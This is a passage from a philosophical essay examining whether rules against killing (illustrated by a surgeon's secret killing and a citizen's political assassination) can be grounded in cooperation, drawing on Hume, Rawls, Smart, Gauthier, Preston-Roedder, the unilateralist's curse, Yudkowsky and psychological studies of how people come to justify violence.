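The oldest attempt comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Hume thought that people respect one another's possessions by a convention that needs no promise. Two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke because each sees that he will get nowhere unless the other rows too. People learn to leave property alone in much the same way, by repeatedly experiencing what happens when they don't. A single act of justice may still do harm. When a good man returns a great fortune to a miser or a seditious bigot, he acts rightly, but "the public is a real sufferer". Hume answers that society can't have the benefits of the scheme without the bad cases, because property has to be stable and only general rules can make it stable.

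That is a good reason for a society not to write an exception for misers into its laws. It is less clear why the good man shouldn't keep the money if he can do it in secret, since the scheme would survive and the public would be better off. Hume raised a selfish version of this problem in his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined a "sensible knave" who thinks honesty a good general policy and quietly profits from the exceptions. Hume admitted he had little to say to a man who felt no revulsion at this, beyond pointing to the peace of mind and clear conscience that the knave gives up. The surgeon's pill would restore her peace of mind by morning, and she is a harder case than the knave because she wants only to save five people.

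Hume's account of moral feeling doesn't help the traveller much either. Hume thought we dislike injustice because we sympathise with the people it hurts, even when they are far away. He thought we then feel the same dislike of our own unjust acts, because "the general rule reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". So the surgeon would probably feel that she was doing wrong, but she could accept this explanation of the feeling and still ask whether the feeling is right about tonight. In *Hume, Justice and Sympathy*, Botros (2015) discusses the related problem that Hume needs a natural motive to give a just act its merit, and such a motive is hard to find. Botros criticises three that commentators have suggested, which are enlightened self-interest, a feigned motive and a just disposition.

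Two of Hume's assumptions also need changing before his account fits the cases here. He thought that people who were benevolent enough would have no use for rules of justice, but the two doctors with rival diagnoses cared only about the villagers and still needed a rule. He also left the body out of the convention because he thought that other people could injure our bodies but gain nothing by it. Transplant surgery now lets one person use a kidney taken from another, so Hume's reasons for making possession stable apply to kidneys too.

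### Rawls on practices

Hume's good man asks what this particular repayment will do. The American philosopher John Rawls (1955) argued in *Two Concepts of Rules* that in many situations this is the wrong question. If a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, the answer is a past event, that the man robbed a bank and a court convicted him. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the answer is the good that prisons do. A legislator designing the penal system should consider its consequences, but a judge working within it should look back to whether this man broke the law.

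Critics of utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total welfare, often say that it would allow the authorities to hang an innocent man to stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asked who would have this power, and under what rules. He imagined an institution called telishment, in which senior judges, in consultation with the chief of police and others, may frame an innocent man during a crime wave whenever they think it best for society. Nobody could easily check that they were using this power properly. People wouldn't know whether a convict was guilty, whether to pity him, or whether they would be framed next. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism was very unlikely to justify telishment.

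The same treatment works well on the secret killing. Suppose hospitals allowed surgeons to kill a patient whenever they were sure of saving more lives and escaping detection. On Rawls's view, people must know the rules of a practice, so they would know about this permission even if each killing stayed secret. Every family that lost someone in surgery would wonder whether the death was deliberate. So the secrecy of an act doesn't support a rule that allows secret acts. Rawls made this point about a promise that a son gives his dying father with no witnesses. If the practice let the son decide on the merits whether to keep such a promise, people could no longer ask for or give promises of this kind, which they often want to do.

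These verdicts depend on a forecast. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) include the question of whether utilitarian considerations would *definitely* rule out telishment, and someone with more faith in officials than Rawls had might doubt that they would. Even if the forecast is right, why should it bind the surgeon, who has only one patient in front of her and is not designing a hospital system?

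Rawls's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. On what he called the summary view, a rule is a record of past decisions. People find again and again that it is best not to tell a dying man what his illness is, and they make a rule of it to save time. Anyone may set the rule aside when a case looks different. On the practice view, the rules come first and make the act possible. You can swing a piece of wood anywhere, but you can't strike out unless you are playing baseball, and a batter who wants a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has not understood the game. Promising is also a practice, and its point is to give up the freedom to decide later on the merits. Someone who breaks a promise and pleads only that this was best on the whole is therefore like the batter. (He may be able to plead that keeping it would have had *extremely severe* consequences.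 Rawls thought that utilitarians would want every practice to admit this defence, which leaves the door open to very high stakes.)

Killing, unlike striking out in baseball, doesn't need a practice to define it. The rule against killing therefore seems to belong with the rule about the dying man, and Rawls accepted that some rules are only maxims of that sort. One could reply that the traveller let the surgeon cut him open because she holds an office with rules. On this view, the office doesn't let her decide when to set its rules aside, so she can't claim that discretion while using the access it gives her.

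This seems right, but it doesn't protect the leader in the earlier example, because the citizen holds no such office. She does take part in elections, which would be pointless if the losers were generally free to overturn the result. But she might say that she understands the practice and is leaving it. A batter who runs off the field to pull a child out of the road isn't confused about baseball in the way that a batter who demands a fourth strike is.

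### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, thought it a mistake to give rules this much authority. An extreme utilitarian judges each act by its consequences, while a restricted utilitarian judges acts by rules and only the rules by their consequences. Philosophers now usually call these views act and rule utilitarianism. Smart agreed that we should generally follow a rule that gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases, because we are often in a hurry or biased in our own favour. But if we have worked out the consequences, can trust our impartiality and know that breaking the rule would be better, he thought that obeying it anyway was "superstitious rule-worship". Similarly, he argued, a sailor who had calculated his position directly and was sure of the calculation would be foolish to believe an almanac instead, even one that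 is right 99 times in 100.

Smart accepted that you should break a promise when doing so would do more good. Suppose a friend dying on a desert island makes you promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. After your rescue, you realise that a hospital could do more good with the fortune, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thought you should give the money to the hospital, though he admitted that out of habit he would probably keep the promise himself. He also thought that if the truth came out, other people would be right to condemn you. He saw no contradiction, because whether an act has good results is a separate question from whether praising or condemning it does. On his view, a man who saved Hitler from drowning in 1938 would have done the wrong thing, but we should praise him because courage of that kind usually saves people who deserve it.

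This distinction seriously threatens the cooperation argument. The facts about reliance and trust might show only that we should condemn, punish and avoid people like the surgeon, and leave open whether she acted wrongly.

The comparison with the almanac leaves out the fact that other people adjust to the rules we keep, whereas the stars don't respond to what sailors believe. A better comparison is the rule that two ships meeting head-on should both turn to starboard. A captain who turns to port because he calculates that it would be slightly quicker may cause a collision, since the other captain is relying on the rule. Smart could accept this and add the other captain's reliance to the calculation. But in the secret killing he would have no reliance to add, since the traveller is unconscious and nobody else will ever act differently because of the killing.

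We might ask the surgeon what would happen if everyone did the same. Smart, following A. K. Stout, pointed out that this question has two forms. The causal form asks whether her act will lead others to do likewise, and it won't. The hypothetical form asks what would happen if they did, whether or not they will, and hospitals would become terrifying. But she could reasonably ask why killings that won't happen should determine whether her five patients live.

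Rule consequentialists try to explain why a rule's usefulness should make breaking it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* defines the full version of their theory as the view that rules are selected solely by the goodness of their consequences, and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. George Berkeley, who may have been the first to hold this view, wrote in 1712 that concern for everyone's welfare should guide us when we frame moral rules, but that in daily life "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

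The best-known modern version is in Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Hooker holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. Those results include the costs of teaching the code and the effects of people's knowing that others accept it. A code that let surgeons kill in secret would do badly for the same reasons as telishment, so the surgeon acts wrongly even if nobody ever finds out. (Hooker makes an exception for preventing disasters, but five deaths in a hospital would hardly count as one.)

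Critics have claimed that this theory collapses into the one it was meant to replace. Oxford University Press's *Study Questions* on Smart's article summarise his version of the charge: restricted utilitarianism becomes extreme utilitarianism if its supporters add a rule to do whatever has the best results. It seems that they should add this rule, since nothing could have better results than perfect obedience to it. Hooker replies that we must judge a code by what happens when real people accept it, with all their errors, special pleading and fear of one another. This reply succeeds for human beings, since a population brought up to do whatever seems best would do worse than one brought up not to kill.

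The charge of rule worship is harder to escape. If good results are all that matters when we choose a code, why do they stop mattering when the surgeon decides whether to follow it? Hooker answers that his theory doesn't start from a duty to produce the best results. He thinks we should accept it because it fits the moral convictions we hold after careful reflection and connects them by a single impartial principle. This is a respectable way to defend a moral theory, but it weakens the cooperation argument considerably, because the conviction that the secret killing is wrong becomes part of the evidence for the theory. If someone lacks that conviction, as Smart might, the code's usefulness gives him no reason to change his mind.

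### Rational dispositions

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, hoped to do without such convictions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that breaking a useful rule can be *irrational*. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what best serves his own aims at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, even if she could gain by defecting, and defects against everyone else.

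Suppose people can read one another's characters, though not perfectly. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, everyone starts from the 1 that each gets when both defect. A constrained maximiser gains 2 whenever she and another recognise each other, and loses 1 whenever a cheat fools her. A cheat gains 4 each time he succeeds. The constrained maximiser therefore does better on average when

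1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 1 + 4*rq*,

which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + 1/(2*r*).

If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than two and a half times *q*. If nobody can tell a cheat from an honest person, *p* equals *q* and the condition fails for every value of *r*. So Gauthier's argument can't condemn the secret killing unless people can tell what sort of person the surgeon is, even though they can't see what she does.

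Suppose a surgeon has good reason to become someone who would never kill a patient, even to save five others. Gauthier claimed that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when the act goes against your aims. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit had already attacked this claim as it appeared in Gauthier's earlier papers. In one of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but the drugged man is still being irrational when he says that he loves his children and therefore wants the robber to kill them. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally. So the surgeon may have excellent reasons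 to become someone who would let the five die, even if letting them die could still be a mistake.

Gauthier narrowed his claim in a 1994 article. Roughly, he argued that it is rational to carry out a plan if you will then do better than if you had never adopted it. This supports keeping a promise that has brought you benefits, but not carrying out a threat that has failed. We can apply this test to the surgeon by counting lives as her payoffs. Sparing the traveller means a net loss of four lives. If her reputation has allowed her to save a dozen people she would otherwise have lost, she is still ahead after sparing him, so she should spare him. If it has allowed her to save only three, she is behind, and the test gives her no reason to spare him. Even if it has allowed her to save a dozen, the test gives her no reason to spare him if killing him could save twenty. Like the envelope game,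 Gauthier's argument supports refusing moderate temptations but not sufficiently large ones.

### Civic trust

In the arguments so far, trust matters because of what people gain from it. In *Civic Trust*, Preston-Roedder (2017) argues that it also matters whether we deserve to be trusted, even if nobody ever learns whether we do.

You have civic trust in other people if you are willing and unafraid to deal with them although they could harm you, and if you rely on their goodwill to keep them from using what they know about you to harm you. The alternatives to relying on goodwill are secrecy, force and constant vigilance. What others know can be ordinary, such as that you have just taken money from a cash machine or that a blow to the head would knock you out. Goodwill can mean respect as well as affection, so you can have civic trust in strangers on a bus. You are *worthy* of civic trust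 if nothing in your character makes it inappropriate for others to trust you this way.

Civic trust is valuable partly because it makes life in a community better. Fear distracts people from what they might otherwise enjoy and drives them apart. Someone who can't trust her neighbours has to hide from them, threaten them or keep watching them, all of which are lonely ways to live. A consequentialist could agree with this. But Preston-Roedder thinks that being worthy of civic trust is also valuable in itself. An unworthy person creates a gulf between himself and the people around him because they have reason to avoid him, even if he hides his character so well that they never notice.

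Preston-Roedder's argument for constraints can be set out in five steps.

1. Anyone who meets the requirements of morality lives in a kind of harmony with people who pursue reasonable aims by reasonable means.
2. This harmony includes being worthy of those people's civic trust.
3. People sometimes have sufficient reason to pursue aims of their own when they could do more good in some other way.
4. Given this, nobody who is willing to do *whatever* has the best results is worthy of their civic trust.
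5. So the requirements of morality include constraints.

Kant and the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who agree on little else, both support the first step. Kant wanted people to act as members of a "kingdom of ends", in which everyone's aims fit together under common laws, and Mill thought that the desire to be in unity with our fellow creatures was a natural motive for acting rightly. The third step is that you can have good enough reason, all things considered, to choose a career you love over a more lucrative one that would let you give more to famine relief. This is a claim about your reasons overall, not about what morality permits.

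To support the fourth step, Preston-Roedder describes a man named Jones, who accepts no constraints and will harm anyone if that gives the best results. If we all had decisive reason to promote the greatest good at every moment, it would make no sense to avoid Jones, because we should want him to sacrifice us whenever that was best. But if we have good reason to go on with our own lives, we also have reason to keep Jones from learning where we live or that our kidneys are healthy, even if he saves so many people that he lowers everyone's risk of harm. We might still tell him about a medical condition so that he could help, but it would be sensible to watch what he did with the information.

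To be worthy of civic trust, according to Preston-Roedder, you must accept three limits on harming others:

- You must not do harm that is unnecessary for the best results.
- You must not intend harm, even as a means to a good end.
- You must not do harm that in fact serves as the means to a good result, even if you don't intend it.

Harm that is only a side effect of doing good doesn't give potential victims the same reason to hide information about themselves. Suppose the police are willing to chase a violent criminal at high speed although they might injure a bystander. They treat what they know about the bystander, such as where he is standing, only as a reason *not* to give chase, so he has no reason to hide it from them. In the same way, a worker on the side track wants the person at the switch to know he is there. But the surgeon treats the traveller's healthy organs as a reason to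 kill him, so the traveller has good reason to conceal them. This fits the experiments in which people distrusted someone who would push a stranger off a footbridge but not someone who would divert a trolley.

The citizen might object that she doesn't intend to harm the leader, since she needs only his removal from office and his death is a side effect. Preston-Roedder considers a similar defence for a doctor who crushes a child's skull during labour to save the mother and claims to intend the crushing but not the death. Whether or not the doctor acts wrongly, people have reason to fear anyone willing to crush their skulls, however she describes her aim. So a trustworthy person must not deliberately involve others in her plans in ways that result in harm to them, and the citizen's plan involves the leader in this way.

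Civic trust explains what is wrong with the secret killing better than the earlier accounts do. The surgeon's willingness to kill made her unworthy of the traveller's trust before she touched him, and neither the cover-up nor the pill can change that. This explanation also doesn't depend on predicting which rules would work best. Preston-Roedder asks us to suppose that society would do somewhat better if the authorities could detain suspected violent criminals without trial. A rule consequentialist would then have to permit such detention. But someone willing to lock people up in this way is unworthy of their civic trust, even if the policy works.

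It may not always be reasonable to avoid Jones. Suppose five of six patients will soon need organs and one will stay healthy, but nobody knows yet which is which. Each has a five-in-six chance of dying with a surgeon who keeps the constraint, but only a one-in-six chance with Jones, so all six would be wise to choose Jones. Preston-Roedder, who already makes an exception for reasonable consent, could reply that by choosing Jones they would be consenting to the risk. Patients in an ordinary hospital have not consented, and many of them know that they are healthy. This reply works, but only because real people know enough about their own position to have something to lose.

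It is also unclear whether the argument holds when the stakes are very high. A man who would kill one person to save five gives every healthy patient a reason to be wary of him, but if he would kill only to save a million people, hardly anyone would ever have that reason. Preston-Roedder himself suggests that the strength of a constraint may depend on how much people mind being sacrificed, and he doesn't say how to weigh being worthy of trust against a very large number of lives.

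Anyone who uses this argument to defend the cooperation argument has to change the fourth premise. The constraint is now justified because keeping it is part of living with other people on decent terms, not because cooperation will last if people keep it. Preston-Roedder accepts that a rule's benefits are part of its rationale, but he denies that they are the main part.

### Whom the killing wrongs

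If the traveller woke up and learned what the surgeon was about to do, he would object that she was about to kill *him*, not that she was weakening public confidence in hospitals. But if killing is wrong because it damages cooperation, his complaint seems to be the same as everyone else's, and it is hard to see why he should have any special standing to object. Similarly, in Thomson's example of the locked box, if we break in to get the drug, we owe payment to the owner, not to everyone who relies on locks.

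The best reply is that a rule can be useful because it gives people claims of their own. Promising is useful partly because the person who receives a promise can demand that you keep it or can release you from it. It would be a poor practice if breaking a promise wronged only society in general. Similarly, a rule against killing would do little for our security if it didn't let each of us refuse on our own behalf. So a rule can exist for everyone's benefit while the duty it creates is owed to the victim. This answers much of the objection, but one case is still hard to explain. Suppose two castaways from peoples that have never met are stranded on an island, with no shared practices and no future together, and one kills the other for his liver. The killer surely wrongs his victim, but it is difficult to find any scheme of cooperation that gave the victim a claim not to be killed.

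Civic trust helps a little here, because a castaway could reasonably want to sleep without fear of his companion. But Preston-Roedder concedes that his account doesn't fully explain why we *owe* it to particular people to keep constraints, though it helps explain why they can release us by consenting. Their authority to demand that we comply seems to him to be largely independent of trust and to need another explanation.

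Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, argues that a constraint is best understood as a rule about one's own record, which leaves almost no role for the victim. Suppose Sylvia has made three comparable promises, and she can keep either those to Asha and Beth or the one to César. If the rule is never to break a promise, she does wrong whatever she chooses, and the rule gives her no guidance. Hammerton thinks it obvious that she should break one promise rather than two. A rule to *minimise her own promise-breaking* implies that she should, and it still forbids her to break a promise so that two strangers can keep theirs. He concludes that constraints are maximising rules, and that this favours a consequentialist explanation of them in which each person has her own ranking of outcomes. Nair, in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, treats theories of this kind as closely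 related to consequentialism but distinct from it, since strict consequentialism uses one ranking for everybody.

A rule to minimise one's own killings over a lifetime can endanger other people. Suppose that yesterday the surgeon poisoned the five patients, that she now regrets it, and that she can save them only with the traveller's organs. She will have killed five people if she leaves him alone but only one if she kills him, so the rule requires her to kill him. Hammerton also considers a rule that counts only what she does at the present moment, which would protect the traveller. People who need to be safe from one another clearly have reason to prefer this second rule, so usefulness can at least help us choose between versions of a constraint. In both versions, though, the traveller matters only because killing him would add to the surgeon's total.

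### People who contribute nothing

The traveller may never have contributed to any cooperative scheme. Hume, in *Of Justice*, part of the *Enquiry*, calls public utility the "sole origin of justice". He concludes that if we lived among rational creatures so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no *justice*. Gauthier similarly accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals, the unborn and people with the most severe congenital disabilities.

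A defender of the cooperation argument could say that a rule against killing works best without exceptions for people who can't contribute. Everyone has been a baby and almost anyone may become disabled, so such exceptions would frighten contributors too. They would also give someone the power to decide who counts. These are good reasons for a broad rule, but they justify protecting people who were never able to contribute only because of what contributors fear for themselves. If we could identify such people with certainty, and if killing them alarmed nobody, those reasons would no longer apply, but killing them would still be wrong.

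Civic trust better explains why it is wrong to sacrifice adults who contribute nothing. An unemployed hermit has reasonable aims and can have reason to hide from Jones, so a trustworthy person must not sacrifice him. It is harder to explain why sacrificing a newborn baby is wrong, because a baby has no projects to pursue openly and can't keep secrets from anyone.

The natural conclusion is that cooperation is only one source of constraints, and that people also have claims that don't depend on it. This weakens the fourth premise, but the constraints still apply to the citizen, since she plainly has to cooperate with the leader and his supporters. It also means that the cooperation argument can't fully explain why killing is wrong.

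### Keeping the rule without believing in it

A consequentialist can accept nearly everything in this section about the value of firm rules and still deny that constraints are true. The philosopher Richard Chappell distinguishes a moral theory's account of what ultimately matters from the norms it is wise to live by. He strongly endorses a norm against violating people's rights, even when a violation seems best, but on instrumental grounds, because he thinks people who follow it will do more good than people who trust rough calculations. For those who find it hard to accept both the theory and the norm, he suggests *deontic fictionalism*. Some religious people think their creed is not literally true but still value its rituals and live by them. Similarly, a deontic fictionalist who says "It is wrong to push the man off the bridge" means that it is wrong according to a story worth living by.

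Fictionalism is a rival to the fourth premise, because it is meant to provide the benefits of constraints without the claim that breaking one is ever wrong in itself. It also avoids a difficulty that worried the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who suspected, in Smart's account, that utilitarians ought not to spread their doctrine too widely because most people would apply it badly. Hume, in the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, predicted that truths harmful to society "will yield to errors, which are salutary and advantageous". A fictionalist needn't deceive anyone, since people can keep up a practice together while knowing that it is a pretence.

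Chappell also asks whether, on reading in a newspaper that the footbridge case had really happened, you would rather learn that five people died or that someone killed one person to save them. He thinks a decent reader would hope for the single death, as long as no greater harm followed. If so, bystanders would have reason to regret a constraint that required letting the five die. A defender of constraints can grant this. You may hope that a burglar gets away with an innocent man's money if it will pay for a child's operation, and still think the man has a complaint against the burglar.

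The weakness of deontic fictionalism is that people may abandon the fiction when they have a strong reason to. Patients would want to know whether the surgeon believed that killing them was wrong or only found it useful to talk that way. Chappell, who prefers to keep the norms without the pretence, replies that people who have lived by good norms since childhood can keep them after learning that the justification is instrumental. This is psychologically plausible and may be enough for ordinary hospitals. But if it were certain that killing the traveller would save the five and do no other harm, neither the fictionalist nor Chappell would have an instrumental reason to spare him, so both have to rely on the claim that the surgeon is never entitled to that certainty.

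## Why one person's judgement that this case is the exception is unreliable

The surgeon in the secret killing knows, by stipulation, that her plan will save five people and that nobody will find out. Real people have only their own estimates. Someone who decides to kill for the general good is probably relying on an unusually bad estimate, even if she is intelligent and means well. The first of Alexander's two explanations of the rule against assassination is that the would-be assassin is wrong about the effects.

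### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for sport. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not, but one person who thought a few could do little harm was enough. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. When each of many people can take some step alone, and each acts if she thinks it would be good for everyone, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's story to illustrate this problem.

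The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. The bidders' guesses about an item's value may be right on average, but the bidder with the highest guess wins, and so has probably paid too much.

In the model, an act has a true value *V*, which is negative if the act would do more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. The chance that a given person wrongly favours a harmful act is then

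*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

and the chance that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a bell curve and *V* is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 per cent.

Suppose that killing a certain leader would do far more harm than good, and that 200 people are in a position to do it. They are good judges, neither selfish nor biased, and each has only an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the killing is justified. The chance that all 200 judge correctly is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one makes the mistake. The average of their estimates of the killing's benefit would probably be close to the truth, but whether the leader is killed depends on the highest estimate.

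The 87 per cent figure assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all 200 read the same newspapers, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one is wrong will be lower. But their agreement will also be weaker evidence that they are right, since anything that misled the citizen has probably misled the friends who agree with her.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to do this.

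- **Deliberate together.** People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. The citizen can hardly do this, because she doesn't know who else could kill the leader and might be arrested for asking. Even fully briefed people often go on disagreeing.
- **Discount your own estimate.** A sensible bidder asks what the item is worth *if* his estimate turns out to be the highest. The citizen should similarly ask what the killing would achieve, given that everyone else who could have done it has decided against it. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.
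- **Defer in action but not in belief.** The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". A rule that only the tallest person may decide would work, because it would leave only one estimate that mattered. More realistically, people could follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve.

The last approach gives the citizen a clear answer. The law forbids murder, and her country has already voted on who should lead it.

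The obvious objection is that people who ignored the majority have done a great deal of good in the past. Bostrom and colleagues raise it with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the war in Vietnam although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. In answer to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that we may remember the successes of such people better than the failures. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse happened to push them in the right direction.

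Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests that the cases are better separated by whether institutions would catch the individual's mistake, as they often do. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer model predicts side effects, because later trials are designed to detect them. The curse matters most where no such protection exists. The public could still judge the documents Ellsberg leaked and decide what to do about the war, but an assassination cannot be undone if others later judge it a mistake.

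*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that the problem affects naive people, and that those who allow for it can avoid it. This is correct, but the citizen could use it to justify making an exception, since she may believe she has already allowed for the problem.

### How often the convinced are right

Suppose killing a public figure is warranted in 1 of every 1,000 cases in which someone seriously considers it. Suppose also that people recognise all of these cases and wrongly judge the killing warranted in only 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 cases, we should then expect the following.

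| | Killing warranted | Killing not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Cases in which the person is convinced | 100 | 999 | 1,099 |

Of the 1,099 people who are convinced that killing is warranted, only 100, or about 9 per cent, are right, and the other 999 feel just as sure. They are all excellent judges, who get 99 cases out of 100 right, but the cases that warrant killing are so rare that mistakes about ordinary cases outnumber them ten to one.

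The result depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 1,000, which is only an illustration. If killing were warranted in 1 case out of 20, about 84 per cent of the people who are convinced would be right. The citizen will want to say that her case belongs to a class where killing is warranted more often. She may be able to show this, but she needs evidence other than the strength of her conviction, which the calculation already includes.

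If a second judge, as reliable as she is and truly independent, also concluded that the killing was warranted, the chance that they were right would rise from 9 to about 91 per cent. If the second judge disagreed, her judgement would have to be wrong, because this example assumes that nobody misses a case that warrants killing. If, more realistically, people miss a tenth of such cases, a single disagreement lowers her chance of being right to less than 1 per cent. Many others have probably disagreed with her already without saying so, since they read the same reports about the health programme, had the same opportunity, and left the leader alone.

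### Corrupted hardware

Random errors are enough to produce these results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argues that when people consider breaking moral rules for the common good, their errors are also biased in their own favour. He thinks humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the group when the act would in fact benefit themselves. For example, a rebel honestly believes he would rule better than the corrupt chief, overthrows him, and then becomes corrupt too, because his ancestors left more descendants by doing the same. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, the feeling that it would be noble to seize power is poor evidence that it would be.

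He concludes that people need rules that sound paradoxical, such as a rule that the tribe's welfare requires them not to murder "even for the good of the tribe". Forbidding murder only when it *seems* beneficial but isn't would not be enough, because everyone who is tempted will reply that this murder really is beneficial.

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) adds a second reason for such rules. Some kinds of action usually go well enough but occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person never considered. Someone who calculates that such an action is worth the risk has left those reasons out of the calculation. Yudkowsky compares the exceptions to winning lottery tickets. Every draw has one, but buying a ticket still isn't sensible, because you can't tell beforehand which one will win.

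Yudkowsky doubts that a careful person could correct their judgement by redoing the calculation with an allowance for bias and unforeseen disasters, because the same brain would decide how large the allowance should be. He also thinks the worst time to ask whether you are wiser than your ethics is when you are tempted to break them. These are good objections to making the allowance on the spot, but they are weaker against someone who decided in advance, in a calm moment, what evidence would justify an exception.

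Yudkowsky doesn't claim that his injunctions hold without exception. One example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case where the murder is right. He then describes the sinking of a Norwegian ferry in the Second World War. Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs had boarded it to destroy a cargo of heavy water that Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman found them and let them stay, thinking they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, but decided this might endanger the mission and only shook his hand. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built the bomb anyway, yet he says he cannot condemn what Haukelid did.

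He regards "the end does not justify the means" as consequentialist reasoning carried out one level higher, and he wouldn't recommend the rule to a society of artificial minds whose estimates were well calibrated. When philosophers ask about pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five, he suggests replying that a human being can never be as certain as the example requires, but he admits that this reply seems like a dodge to him.

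His evolutionary story is a conjecture about people who stand to gain power, so it fits some cases better than others. The citizen wants nothing for herself, though she would see her side win and might enjoy being the person who saved thousands of lives. To find out whether such motives distort judgements about violence, we need evidence from people who have been asked to make those judgements.

### How people come to think violence justified

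Berntzen, Cappelen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 2,030 Americans in January 2024 and analysed the answers of those who leaned towards one of the two main parties. Each respondent read about a political rally that opponents disrupted by either shouting or physically obstructing it, after which some attendees beat them up. The researchers varied which party held the rally and which party's supporters were beaten, or left the parties out.

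On a scale from 1 (completely unjustified) to 7 (completely justified), people gave the beating an average of 3.06 when the victims came from the other party and 2.28 when they came from their own. Among strong Republicans, 30 per cent called it justified to beat Democrats, but only 11 per cent to beat Republicans. Among strong Democrats, 27 per cent called it justified to beat Republicans and 10 per cent to beat Democrats. People in both parties thought violence more justified when the provocation was worse, but the gap between their ratings for the other party's victims and their own party's didn't shrink.

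The experiment can't separate dislike of the victims from loyalty to the attackers, because victims and attackers always belonged to different parties. It also concerned a beating among ordinary citizens. An earlier study of political homicide found no partisan bias, possibly because so few people approved of homicide at all, so we can't assume the same gap exists for killing a leader. Still, many people apply a double standard to violence even when they have nothing personal to gain.

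Moral feelings can also change what people believe about the facts. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe an experiment in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* in which participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty was inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays didn't mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit. Yet participants who were persuaded to oppose the death penalty came to believe that it prevented less crime and killed more innocent people, and the beliefs of those persuaded to support it shifted in the opposite direction. In a separate study, people who thought it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley also thought his body less likely to stop it.

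This evidence suggests that a person's feelings about an act can influence her estimate of the stakes, so she may not work out the stakes independently before asking whether they are high enough. Someone who is horrified by killing may *underestimate* the good it would do. But once the citizen has begun to feel that the leader deserves to die, her estimate of how many lives his death would save may rise.

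In *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* (2019), the political neuroscientist Leor Zmigrod, with Rentfrow and Robbins, studied how people's general style of thinking relates to their support for violence. They tested 304 people in Britain and 743 in the United States. In one task, participants sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. In another, they looked for a word that linked three others. The Americans also listed unusual uses for a brick and a newspaper. Participants then said how far they agreed with statements such as "Hurting other people is acceptable if it means protecting the United Kingdom."

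People who did worse on these tests of mental flexibility were more willing to fight for their country in this sense. The correlations were modest, between −0.13 and −0.24, so no single test accounted for more than about 6 per cent of the variation. The study can't show that rigid thinking causes support for violence, and rigidity isn't the same as bending the evidence to suit one's side. But among the British participants who said they would jump in front of a trolley to save five compatriots, the less flexible thinkers were more confident that they would really do it. A citizen's readiness to die for a cause is therefore poor evidence of having thought about it well.

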